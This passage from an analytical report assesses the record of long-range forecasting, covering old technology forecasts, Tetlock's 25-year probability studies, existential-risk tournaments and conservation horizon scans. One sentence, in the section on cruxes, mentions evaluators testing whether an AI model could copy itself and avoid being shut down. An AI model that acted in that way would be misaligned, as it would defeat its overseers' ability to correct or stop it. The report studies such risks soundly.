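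One of his examples of a precise forecast is a 1972 prediction that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Scientists measure the concentration continuously, so anybody can check the forecast. It was about 370 parts per million in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast was slightly wrong. It would still count as a success under the 30 per cent rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to miss by just over eight years. The verdict can therefore depend on the rule, even when the forecast is precise and the facts are known.

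Experts predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988". Research into the history of meteorology can't settle whether they were right, because we don't know how often they thought a forecast had to be correct, or how many days ahead, to count as reliable. A farmer who needed to know about tomorrow's rain might have called the prediction true before 1972, while one planning next month's harvest might call it false today.

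Mullins's team often had to guess what a forecast meant. They rated about 41 per cent of the forecasts they checked as needing moderate or considerable interpretation. One forecast was that soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, had been in use since 1942, so the team assumed they had probably misunderstood the forecast.

A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. The team checking this forecast found two sources, but both gave figures for other years, and the count also depends on where a city's boundaries are drawn. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist. Such problems will be more common in forecasts for people born a century from now, because the countries, statistics and even concepts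 the forecasts mention may have disappeared.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether they were overconfident. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time was overconfident if they claimed to be 90 per cent sure of each one, but not if they gave each a 50 per cent chance. Muehlhauser could accuse Kahn and Wiener of overconfidence only because they had indicated unusually clearly how sure they were.

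These forecasters had little reason to fear a bad score. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who wrote or funded the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. A report that alarmed or excited readers in 1972 could bring its authors attention at once, while an error might take 30 years to emerge. Forecasters who expected to be graded might have been more careful, but we cannot tell from the old record how much better they would have done. Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political and economic experts avoided most of these faults by design.

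### How much the judge matters

The futurist Andy Hines was surprised that Albright's panel scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts at only 45 per cent, because he and his colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67 per cent. He rescored Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations and found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close. His strict total is near the panel's, which suggests that the panel was not unusually harsh. Counting the near misses would have raised his total to 74 per cent.

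Agreement on a total can also hide disagreement about individual forecasts. The members of Albright's panel differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had happened. They agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". When their judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave special weight to the judges who knew the subject best. By their two more generous measures, 81 per cent of the forecasts were right if a score of at least one half was enough, and 89 per cent were right if a forecast only had to point to a line of research that was still promising.

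Choices like these help explain how writers can reach opposite conclusions about futurists' record. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considered how predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had scored, and judged that the record of futurists seemed "fine". Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored futurists much more harshly. The two disagree partly because they relied largely on different people's predictions. How they treated vague and easy predictions can explain a great deal more of the disagreement.

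Judges can report very different success rates for the same predictions without making a factual mistake. For example, if a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 30 were clearly right, 30 were clearly wrong and 40 were too vague to settle, a judge who excludes the vague ones will report a success rate of 50 per cent. A judge who thinks a futurist should have to earn credit will count them as failures and report 30 per cent, and one who accepts any reasonable reading that fits the facts may report 70 per cent. If 20 of the 30 correct predictions were obvious at the time, such as that computers would become cheaper, a judge who wants evidence of insight will exclude those too. If that judge also counts the vague predictions as failures, the success rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent.

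Which figure to use depends on the reader's purpose. The 50 per cent may be enough for an investor deciding whether to read futurists at all, because a vague prediction can still suggest a useful idea. A legislator needs the stricter figure, because a law has to apply to something definite, and a prediction that everybody would have made anyway is no help in writing one.

### Devices and their consequences

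Nearly all of these scores measure whether a technology arrived, which is the first of the three factors in a long-run effect. Kott and Perconti asked whether a weapon existed and worked, and deliberately ignored how many armies had bought it or how it had changed warfare. They argued that readiness is much easier to judge objectively than impact. They are right, and that is also why there is so little evidence on the questions that technology assessors ask. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of pervasive computer use in business is closer to a social forecast than most on their list, but a judge could mark it correct without asking who had lost work or gained power as a result.

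Mullins's sample included forecasts about society, such as the size of populations and economies. Those about the economy did worst, with 17 successes out of 91. The social forecasts described where a society was heading, but seldom what a particular technology would do to it. Muehlhauser considers some forecasts impossible to judge, including one from 1983 that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a "significant number" of American farms by 2000. A change in who owns the land could matter to several generations, but the forecasters never said how many farms would be significant.

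The carbon dioxide forecast is a partial exception. It concerned an industrial by-product that accumulates slowly and will affect people not yet born, and it was off by only about five years. This fits the theory that slow physical processes are among the easier things to foresee, but it is a single example, and only 7 of the 24 environmental forecasts that Mullins checked succeeded.

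## Probability forecasts over 5 to 25 years

The old technology forecasts seldom included probabilities, and few of their writers expected anyone to check their accuracy. In the late 20th century, the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided both problems by asking specialists in world politics for numerical probabilities on questions that would later have definite answers. Most of the questions were about the next one to five years, and on those the specialists struggled to outperform well-educated people from other fields. He also asked some questions about the next 25 years, the last of which reached its end date in 2022.

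### Bombs and borders

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 each considered 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, from Pakistan and North Korea to Brazil and Sweden. They estimated the chance that each candidate would officially declare itself a nuclear power, and test a weapon, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders through secession, force or negotiation. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group counted as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group counted as specialists in border disputes.

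Of the candidate countries, only India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared and tested nuclear weapons by 2022. Nine of the 40 possible border changes had happened.

Each forecast received a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Tetlock's team compared the participants with a baseline that gave every change a probability of zero, and with another that used the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

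| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| True frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders:** "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

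Specialists in nuclear weapons had a clear advantage at 10 and 25 years, while specialists in borders had none at any horizon. Over five years, so few countries acquired nuclear weapons that a forecast of "no change" was as accurate as the specialists' forecasts and slightly more accurate than everyone else's.

A second measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that the AUC for 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for non-specialists. For borders, it fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25, and specialists had no lasting advantage. An official who acted whenever the specialists' five-year probability reached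 30 per cent would have caught 82 per cent of the new nuclear powers and raised false alarms in only 4 per cent of the other cases.

These results depend on three countries. The 25-year forecasts covered five events, because the organisers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997 but about India only in 1988. Four of the five came within about ten years of the forecast. Pakistan's 1998 tests, for example, count in favour of 25-year forecasts made only the year before. The exception was North Korea's first weapon test in 2006, which came 18 years after the 1988 forecasts. The results are therefore better evidence that specialists can tell which countries will *not* build a bomb for 25 years than that they can predict a new nuclear power that far ahead.

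Tetlock and colleagues list several weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and participants had about a minute for each country. The scale moved in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 per cent had to call it zero, and 65 per cent of all the judgements were zeros. Nobody had planned the long-range questions as a separate study. Sceptics could add that high scores were easy to get because any newspaper reader could rule out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock's team replies that the specialists still did better when only the harder cases counted, such as the three new nuclear powers together with Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The specialists were not right about all of these countries, and on average they gave Iran a 52 per cent chance of testing a weapon within 25 years, slightly more than the non-specialists did.

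### Why the questions were about slow change

Tetlock's team wanted questions that were hard but not impossible to forecast. Asking who will be president of the United States in 25 years would only measure luck, because nobody could know. The team looked for things that change rarely and have known causes, and kept those that changed in between 5 and 25 per cent of cases over 25 years. They compare the forecaster to a structural engineer, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate from the slope and the soil how quickly the risk rises.

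This choice limits what the results can support. In 1988 the atomic bomb was more than 40 years old. The participants knew what it did, roughly how hard it was to build and which governments wanted one, so they were forecasting the spread of a mature technology, not its invention or its effects on people. A question about how many countries will have a law like the 90-day wait by 2050 would resemble theirs. Whether people will lose control of an AI system is a very different question, because it has never happened and there is no list of countries where it nearly did.

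The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested, in a commentary that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious. Building a nuclear weapon, for example, requires particular materials and skills, and a leader who thinks it is worth the sanctions, whereas borders change for too many different reasons for anyone to master them all. If Treisman is right, an assessor can get some idea of whether to trust a field's specialists by asking whether they agree on what would have to happen before the event they are forecasting.

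Another commentator, Paul Poast, pointed out that officials need to know how their choices would change a probability, as well as the probability itself. An estimate that Iran has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear power is useful, but an estimate of how tightening or easing US sanctions would change that chance is much more useful. Tarsney made the same distinction between predicting an event and predicting the effect of a choice. The 25-year scores measure only predictions of events.

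### How a small yearly risk adds up

The participants had to give cumulative risks, meaning the chance that something would happen at least once within the period. If the chance in any one year is f, and each year is independent of the others, the chance over T years is

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

This is 1 minus the earlier formula for an effect's survival. With a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues use the 1 per cent as an illustration, not an estimate.

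People make several mistakes when estimating risks over long periods. Given a 1 per cent yearly risk of war, some add up the yearly figures and conclude that war within a century is certain. Others in effect average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is also 1 per cent. Still others settle on a number for the first period and barely change it for longer ones, giving, for example, 50 per cent for 5 years and 60 per cent for both 10 and 25.

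The later figures given by forecasters in the study were closer on average to what the formula implied (8 percentage points away) than to the result of simple addition (10 points away). But most of those who began with a risk of 10 per cent or more raised it too slowly. A 10 per cent risk over 5 years comes to 41 per cent over 25 if the risk is the same in every 5-year period. The specialists in nuclear weapons were the closest to the formula and also the most accurate.

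Forecasters can have good reason to depart from the formula. Someone who thought that India would test a weapon either soon or never was right to give similar figures for 10 and 25 years. Tetlock's team accepts that risks may change over time, but doubts that this explains the answers about borders. The coarse scale also caused larger errors over long periods. Someone who put a risk at 4 per cent over 5 years had to record it as zero, yet the same risk compounds to 18 per cent over 25 years.

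Small annual risks are worth debating for the sake of future generations because they add up over time. A danger with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year has a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring during a two-year Congress, and almost a 10 per cent chance over a century.

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists gave 5 per cent for the next 10 years and 11 per cent for the next 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but we cannot tell from this outcome alone whether they judged the risk well or the world was lucky. Over 100 years the two groups hardly differed, at 40 and 42 per cent, so relying only on the better forecasters would barely have changed the century-long estimate.

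Tetlock's team recommends a harsher scoring rule for catastrophes. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for one who gave it 10 per cent. A logarithmic score penalises the first forecaster twice as much as the second. That gives forecasters more reason to worry about rare disasters, but it cannot be applied to a disaster that leaves nobody to do the scoring.

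### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because forecasters wait too long to find out whether they were right and it is hard to find earlier events that can stand in for the distant outcome. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different format in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions) made forecasts, explained them and argued with one another. The institute rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

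The median expert's final forecast was a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. They suggest it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome won't be known soon enough to embarrass them. The forecasts of those most worried about AI support this explanation, because they were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years. These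 participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The format may have caused some of the failure. In the discussion below the institute's announcement, several participants blamed slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates, and one said he had forgotten his own reasoning by the time feedback arrived. Readers also noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The two groups therefore differed in more than subject knowledge and forecasting skill.

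A separate survey of the public is another reason to be cautious about the numbers. People who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who stated it as a percentage. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect on the tournament's participants was probably smaller, but nobody had measured it.

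### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and experts on AI 8.6 per cent. Across this question and three others on standard tests of language models, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

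Forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so a legislator cannot correct experts' forecasts by discounting them by a fixed amount.

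Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple baselines, which assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. This resembles the five-year results for nuclear weapons. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions over two or three years.

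The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat a forecast that trends would continue. Averaging also helped in the 25-year study, most of all at the longest horizon. A committee that wants a forecast should therefore combine many people's answers and compare the result with the trend line before paying for more forecasting. Combining forecasts cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares, as the Olympiad result shows.

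### Short-term accuracy and the year 2100

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and compared their beliefs about the risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and concern about the risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

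Superforecasters earned their track record on questions about the next year or two, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to 2100. Their short-term scores therefore do not establish the reliability of their median estimate of a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Nor does their failure to predict the Olympiad result show that they are wrong about the danger, because people who were more accurate over the 38 questions did not tend to give higher estimates of risk.

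Short-term skill may still be useful for long-range questions, despite the missing correlation. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and the early questions may have been poorly chosen. Suppose a senator has two advisers who disagree about whether to fear an AI catastrophe by 2100. If both gave a 60 per cent chance to some event due in 2025, the senator would learn nothing from its occurrence about which of them to believe. If one gave 60 per cent and the other 30, its occurrence would double the odds in favour of the one who gave 60. The tournament had few questions that divided the two sides in this way. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes the finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

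The ability to predict other participants' answers did correlate with beliefs about risk. People who were better at it gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. The institute is testing this ability as an early sign of reliability, but people who can predict others' answers may not be good at predicting events. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030 and should show whether accuracy over 2 or 3 years predicts accuracy over 8 years, which is still much shorter than 78 years.

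### Looking for a question that would change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people and a single subject, the risk from AI. Its *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median worried participant spent 31.

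The worried and sceptical groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of this movement had causes outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

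The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent, averaged over the possible answers.

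Despite such a small change, the answer could still move some people. The institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of a "yes". A yes would more than triple that person's estimate, to 3.37 per cent, though this is still far below 20 per cent. A no would lower it to 0.41 per cent. The two groups also mostly wanted to know different things. The sceptics asked for demonstrations of harmful behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems safe. A legislature that postpones its decision until 2030 in the hope that the experts will agree by then will probably be disappointed, at least judging by the questions these participants could think of.

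Both groups nevertheless thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields (the sceptics' median was 90 per cent and the worried group's 88). They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. For a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30 per cent and the worried group 40.

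The two groups disagree much less about what could happen to distant generations than about what will happen this century, so a sceptic's low figure for 2100 does not mean that the sceptic thinks people born later are safe. However, nobody can score a thousand-year forecast, and agreement among 22 people is not evidence that they are right.

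## Horizon scans and what became of the issues they flagged

Horizon scanners try to find the questions to ask, rather than answering ones set by others, as the forecasters in these tournaments did. In one of the best-documented scans, a panel led by William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has published an annual list since 2009 of 15 developments that could help or harm biodiversity. The organisers have also checked what became of their early choices, which scanners rarely do.

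The idea of horizon scanning for conservation came from a failure to anticipate the effects of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote them, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent much later. Sutherland and Ockendon suggest in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues identify three moments when a scan might have identified it: when researchers developed the technology, when farmers first grew the crops commercially, and when people began to campaign for biofuels. In Collingridge's terms, conservationists would have known more at each successive moment but had less chance to change course.

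### From 96 candidates to 15

The latest scan, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues' *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, had a panel of 26 members, including scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five developments that were new or little known and might affect wildlife within the next 5 to 10 years. Members also asked their contacts for ideas in person, by email and on social media, consulting an estimated 700 people. This produced 96 candidates. The organisers set aside six about shifts in government funding, which were already happening, and merged duplicates, leaving 88.

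In the first round, every member privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. People tire as they work through a long list, so the organisers sent it out in three different orders. They then converted each person's scores into ranks so that generous and harsh markers could be compared.

The highest-ranked issues went forward, with some exceptions. The organisers replaced one that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered. Three more were too well known, meaning that over 55 per cent of the panel (at least 15 of the 26) had heard of them. Members could argue for keeping an issue that would otherwise have been dropped, and they saved one this way. After these changes, 35 issues remained.

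Before the workshop in September 2025, each member looked into four or five of these issues that were not their own. At the workshop, the panel discussed the 35 issues one at a time, and members scored each issue again right after discussing it. The organisers revealed the 15 issues with the best median ranks only at the end.

### Keeping prominent people from deciding the list

The organisers call this a modified Delphi technique. Like other Delphi surveys, it relies on anonymity to keep prominent members from swaying the rest. Submissions carry no names, so members can give an idea a low score without knowing whose it was. Members also score alone, both before and after the discussion, so they can listen to a famous professor and still vote the other way. In the version Sutherland, Dias and colleagues describe in *A horizon scan of emerging global biological conservation issues for 2020*,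 each issue is investigated by two people who are unlikely to be experts on it. Non-experts have less of a stake in the answer, and the experts can still add what they know at the meeting.

The first scan used average scores, but the organisers later switched to the median to reduce bias. One enthusiast can shift an average a lot without changing the median. If four members rank an issue 30th, 32nd, 35th and 40th, and an enthusiast ranks it first, the average rank is 27.6 and the median is 32. If the enthusiast had ranked it 31st instead, the average would have been 33.6 and the median still 32.

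These protections are incomplete because panel members still meet and talk, so a persuasive speaker can change votes even in a secret ballot. Voting rules also cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. Sutherland and Ockendon admit they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. The 2009 panel also acknowledged that a different team might have chosen different issues.

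### The 2009 list, ten years later

The first panel chose its 15 issues from 61 candidates. In 2019 the organisers published *Ten Years On*, a review of what had happened to those 15. Five, including microplastics, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to monitor the environment, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

The reviewers judged effect by summarising the research on each topic, tracking how many scientific and news articles mentioned it before and after the scan, and holding another Delphi-style vote on how much its importance had changed. Article counts measure attention, and a topic can get wide news coverage before it has changed anything on a farm or in the sea. The 2009 panel was interested in synthetic meat because it might reduce demand for farmland, but article counts cannot show whether it has. The organisers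 were also assessing their own scan. Sutherland and Ockendon write that "almost all" the issues had grown in importance, which is generous given that three had not emerged and a fourth had had little effect.

Eleven successes out of 15 is 73 per cent. We can't judge whether that is good without knowing what became of the 46 candidates that the panel left out. If about 34 of those also had moderate or widespread effects, their success rate would be the same as that of the chosen issues, and two rounds of scoring would have added nothing to the initial search. If only ten did, the panel was good at picking the issues that would have such effects.

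The review also started from the list, so it could not identify important developments the panel had missed. A better test would be to ask outside specialists, without showing them the list, which developments mattered most to wildlife in the 2010s, and then count how many the panel had caught. Ten years may also be too short to identify false alarms. For example, the 2009 list included volcanic eruptions beneath thinning polar ice. The panel called the timing of these eruptions unpredictable, so a decade without a large one would not show that the warning was mistaken.

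The evidence on uptake comes from a survey of 12 conservation organisations that the organisers ran in 2010 and repeated in 2018. In 2010, 77 per cent of respondents had not heard of the microplastics issue and 54 per cent had not heard of synthetic meat. By 2018, awareness and involvement had increased for most topics, and involvement had grown most for microplastics and mobile sensing.

The 2010 answers are good evidence that the panel knew about microplastics before its audience did. The scan carried a finding from one group of specialists to people who could use it; the panel cited a paper on plastic fragments in the sea that had appeared in *Science* in 2004. The 2018 answers are much weaker evidence that anybody acted because of the scan, since journalists and other scientists were also spreading the news and the survey had no comparison group of organisations that had never seen the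 list. Still, the exercise had a budget of only £9,000 a year when Sutherland and Ockendon wrote, so it would not have to influence many decisions to be worthwhile.

A scan's influence is easier to trace when the scanners work directly for decision-makers. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which has served the Australian government since 2006, combines automatic searches of news and social media with human reviewers. It picked up a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searches showed that other farms closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The scan clearly changed a rule, but the disease was already known and the danger was immediate.

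### Scans for catastrophic and lasting harm

Researchers have used the same kind of procedure for technologies that could do damage on a larger scale. Two scans of biological engineering, published in 2017 and 2020, each identified 20 issues. The 2020 list included malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain, and gene drives in agriculture. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance allows, so it can spread through a wild population and may be very hard to reverse. It is too early to review either scan as the conservation panel reviews its own lists, which it does after ten years.

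The 2026 conservation list includes one such danger, "mirror life". Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things mostly use only one. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines. A whole cell made of these mirror molecules might escape immune defences and existing antimicrobial drugs. Sutherland and colleagues stress that nobody knows whether such a cell is feasible. Some scientists have called for urgent action to prevent mirror life, while others oppose limits on the research. As with microplastics, specialists had raised the alarm before the list appeared. *Signals and sensemaking*, by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, also reports leading biologists' calls to address the risk.

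If governments heeded this warning and nobody built a mirror cell, a ten-year review would record only that the issue had not emerged. The conservation panel has already faced a milder version of this problem. In 2016 it warned that retreating ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents this for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether listing an issue affected its outcome.

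Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the purpose of scanning as preparedness rather than accuracy. That is a sensible aim, but it needs its own evidence, because otherwise no outcome could count against a scan. The evidence could be a monitoring programme or a contingency plan that somebody started because of the list.

The scoring rules also leave out how long an effect would last, because members judge impact over only 5 to 10 years. Drones in Ukraine trail fibre-optic cables, typically 5 to 20 kilometres long, and the abandoned plastic may persist for centuries. The same list includes appetite-suppressing drugs, which might reduce demand for beef and therefore for pasture. The drugs could have the larger effect over ten years, but diets can change back. A panel working on behalf of future generations could separately score how hard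 each effect would be to reverse, and might then rank the cables higher.

### What scanners report about AI

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2016* (2016) included artificial superintelligence in the conservation panel's list. WILDLABS (2016), an online conservation network, counted it among the nine potential threats on that list. In the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues report that "the rise of artificial superintelligence" has undergone rapid development, citing conservationists' use of AI to identify species, process recordings and make maps. None of these uses is superintelligence, which OpenAI still described as a future technology in November 2026. The 2016 entry therefore counts as a success only if progress in AI short of superintelligence is enough. The panel reviewed only six of its 15 issues from 2016, so the exercise does not give a success rate.

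The 2026 list has three entries about AI, all looking 5 to 10 years ahead. One is small models that run on cheap, battery-powered devices and can recognise an animal's call in a remote forest without an internet connection. Another is computer chips that use light instead of electricity. They would need less energy for each calculation, but wider use of AI could still increase total energy use. The last is the "digital twin", a detailed simulation of a real system such as a city or the climate. Relying on it could lead managers to neglect fieldwork.

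The small devices analyse a recording on the spot and may not have room to store it. If the recording were not kept, scientists who later developed a better method could not reanalyse it, and people born later could not check the model's conclusions about which species had lived in a forest.

None of the three entries concerns a loss of human control. This may be because the panel's rules remove issues that most members have already heard of, which would tend to exclude the most prominent debates about AI. The absence of a risk from a horizon scan is therefore not evidence that the risk is small.

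The European Commission's ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, also have a horizon scan. SAEGE (2026) published the latest edition, *Emerging Ethical Issues for Policymakers*, on 12 October. SAEGE is an EU-funded project that supports the group, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The scan's subject terms include mirror life, digitalisation and technology sovereignty. The last two bear on AI, but AI is not itself a listed term.

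When organisers do ask about AI directly, their question influences which issues the panel lists. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* (2024) looked for applications likely to bring significant benefits and identified 21. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2026) considered military uses of AI to enhance human performance and raised the possibility that attackers could hack neural devices connected to AI. The Nuffield Council's scanners were looking at threats to health, and noted that misuse of frontier AI tools could create new biological risks. A Senate committee that wants early warning of problems with a 90-day wait would therefore have to commission a scan of AI development itself. The panel would need people who build the models, and private scoring would let them vote against their employers' interests.

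### Language models as brainstorming partners

Before the 2026 conservation workshop, the organisers discovered that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. The panel examined both with extra care, and neither reached the final 15. This is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written ideas, because two issues picked at random from the shortlist of 35 would both have missed the final list about 32 per cent of the time.

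Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI assistance more systematically. They first held five workshops with 28 people to design the assistance. In ten further workshops, 54 people worked in teams, some with the AI and some without. The teams listed the possible effects of an AI product, sorted them into groups, and proposed remedies for the harmful ones. The two products were a chatbot companion and a system for allocating donated kidneys.

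The study adapted two structured methods and compared them with unstructured brainstorming. In *empathy mapping*, a team picks someone the product would affect and writes down what that person would see, hear, think and feel. In a *futures wheel*, the team puts a trend in the centre, such as the widespread use of chatbot companions, and asks what would happen next. The answers form a ring around the trend, and the team repeats the question for each answer until there are three rings. A team might go from chatbot companions to less time with friends, then fewer marriages, then a smaller population. The wheel can help a team find distant effects, but each added step makes the outcome less likely, and someone still has to estimate by how much.

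For the chatbot, the AI improved the teams' experience of the session and the quality of their work, on measures such as the plausibility and uniqueness of the effects they listed. For the kidney system, it did little to improve quality. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be less useful for subjects that demand deep expertise. Participants used it less when first producing ideas than when sorting them and choosing remedies, and they preferred to decide for themselves when to ask for help. The researchers recommend that in the early stage AI offer hints instead of finished answers, and intervene only when a team is stuck.

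The sample is small, and the researchers chose the two products to differ in both risk level under EU law and specialisation, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. They also measured the quality of the ideas when they were proposed, not whether the effects later occurred. A team that proposed a seemingly far-fetched effect on people born in 2070 could have lost marks for plausibility even if the effect eventually occurred.

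## Technologies whose harms reached later generations

The conservation panel reviews its choices after ten years, but some harms take several decades to appear. Researchers have to turn to history to learn whether anyone could have foreseen those harms. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) consists mostly of cases in which warnings came long before effective action. For each case, the first volume set out to establish when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what later decision-makers could learn. Its contributors found the question about costs the hardest to answer.

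### Leaded petrol

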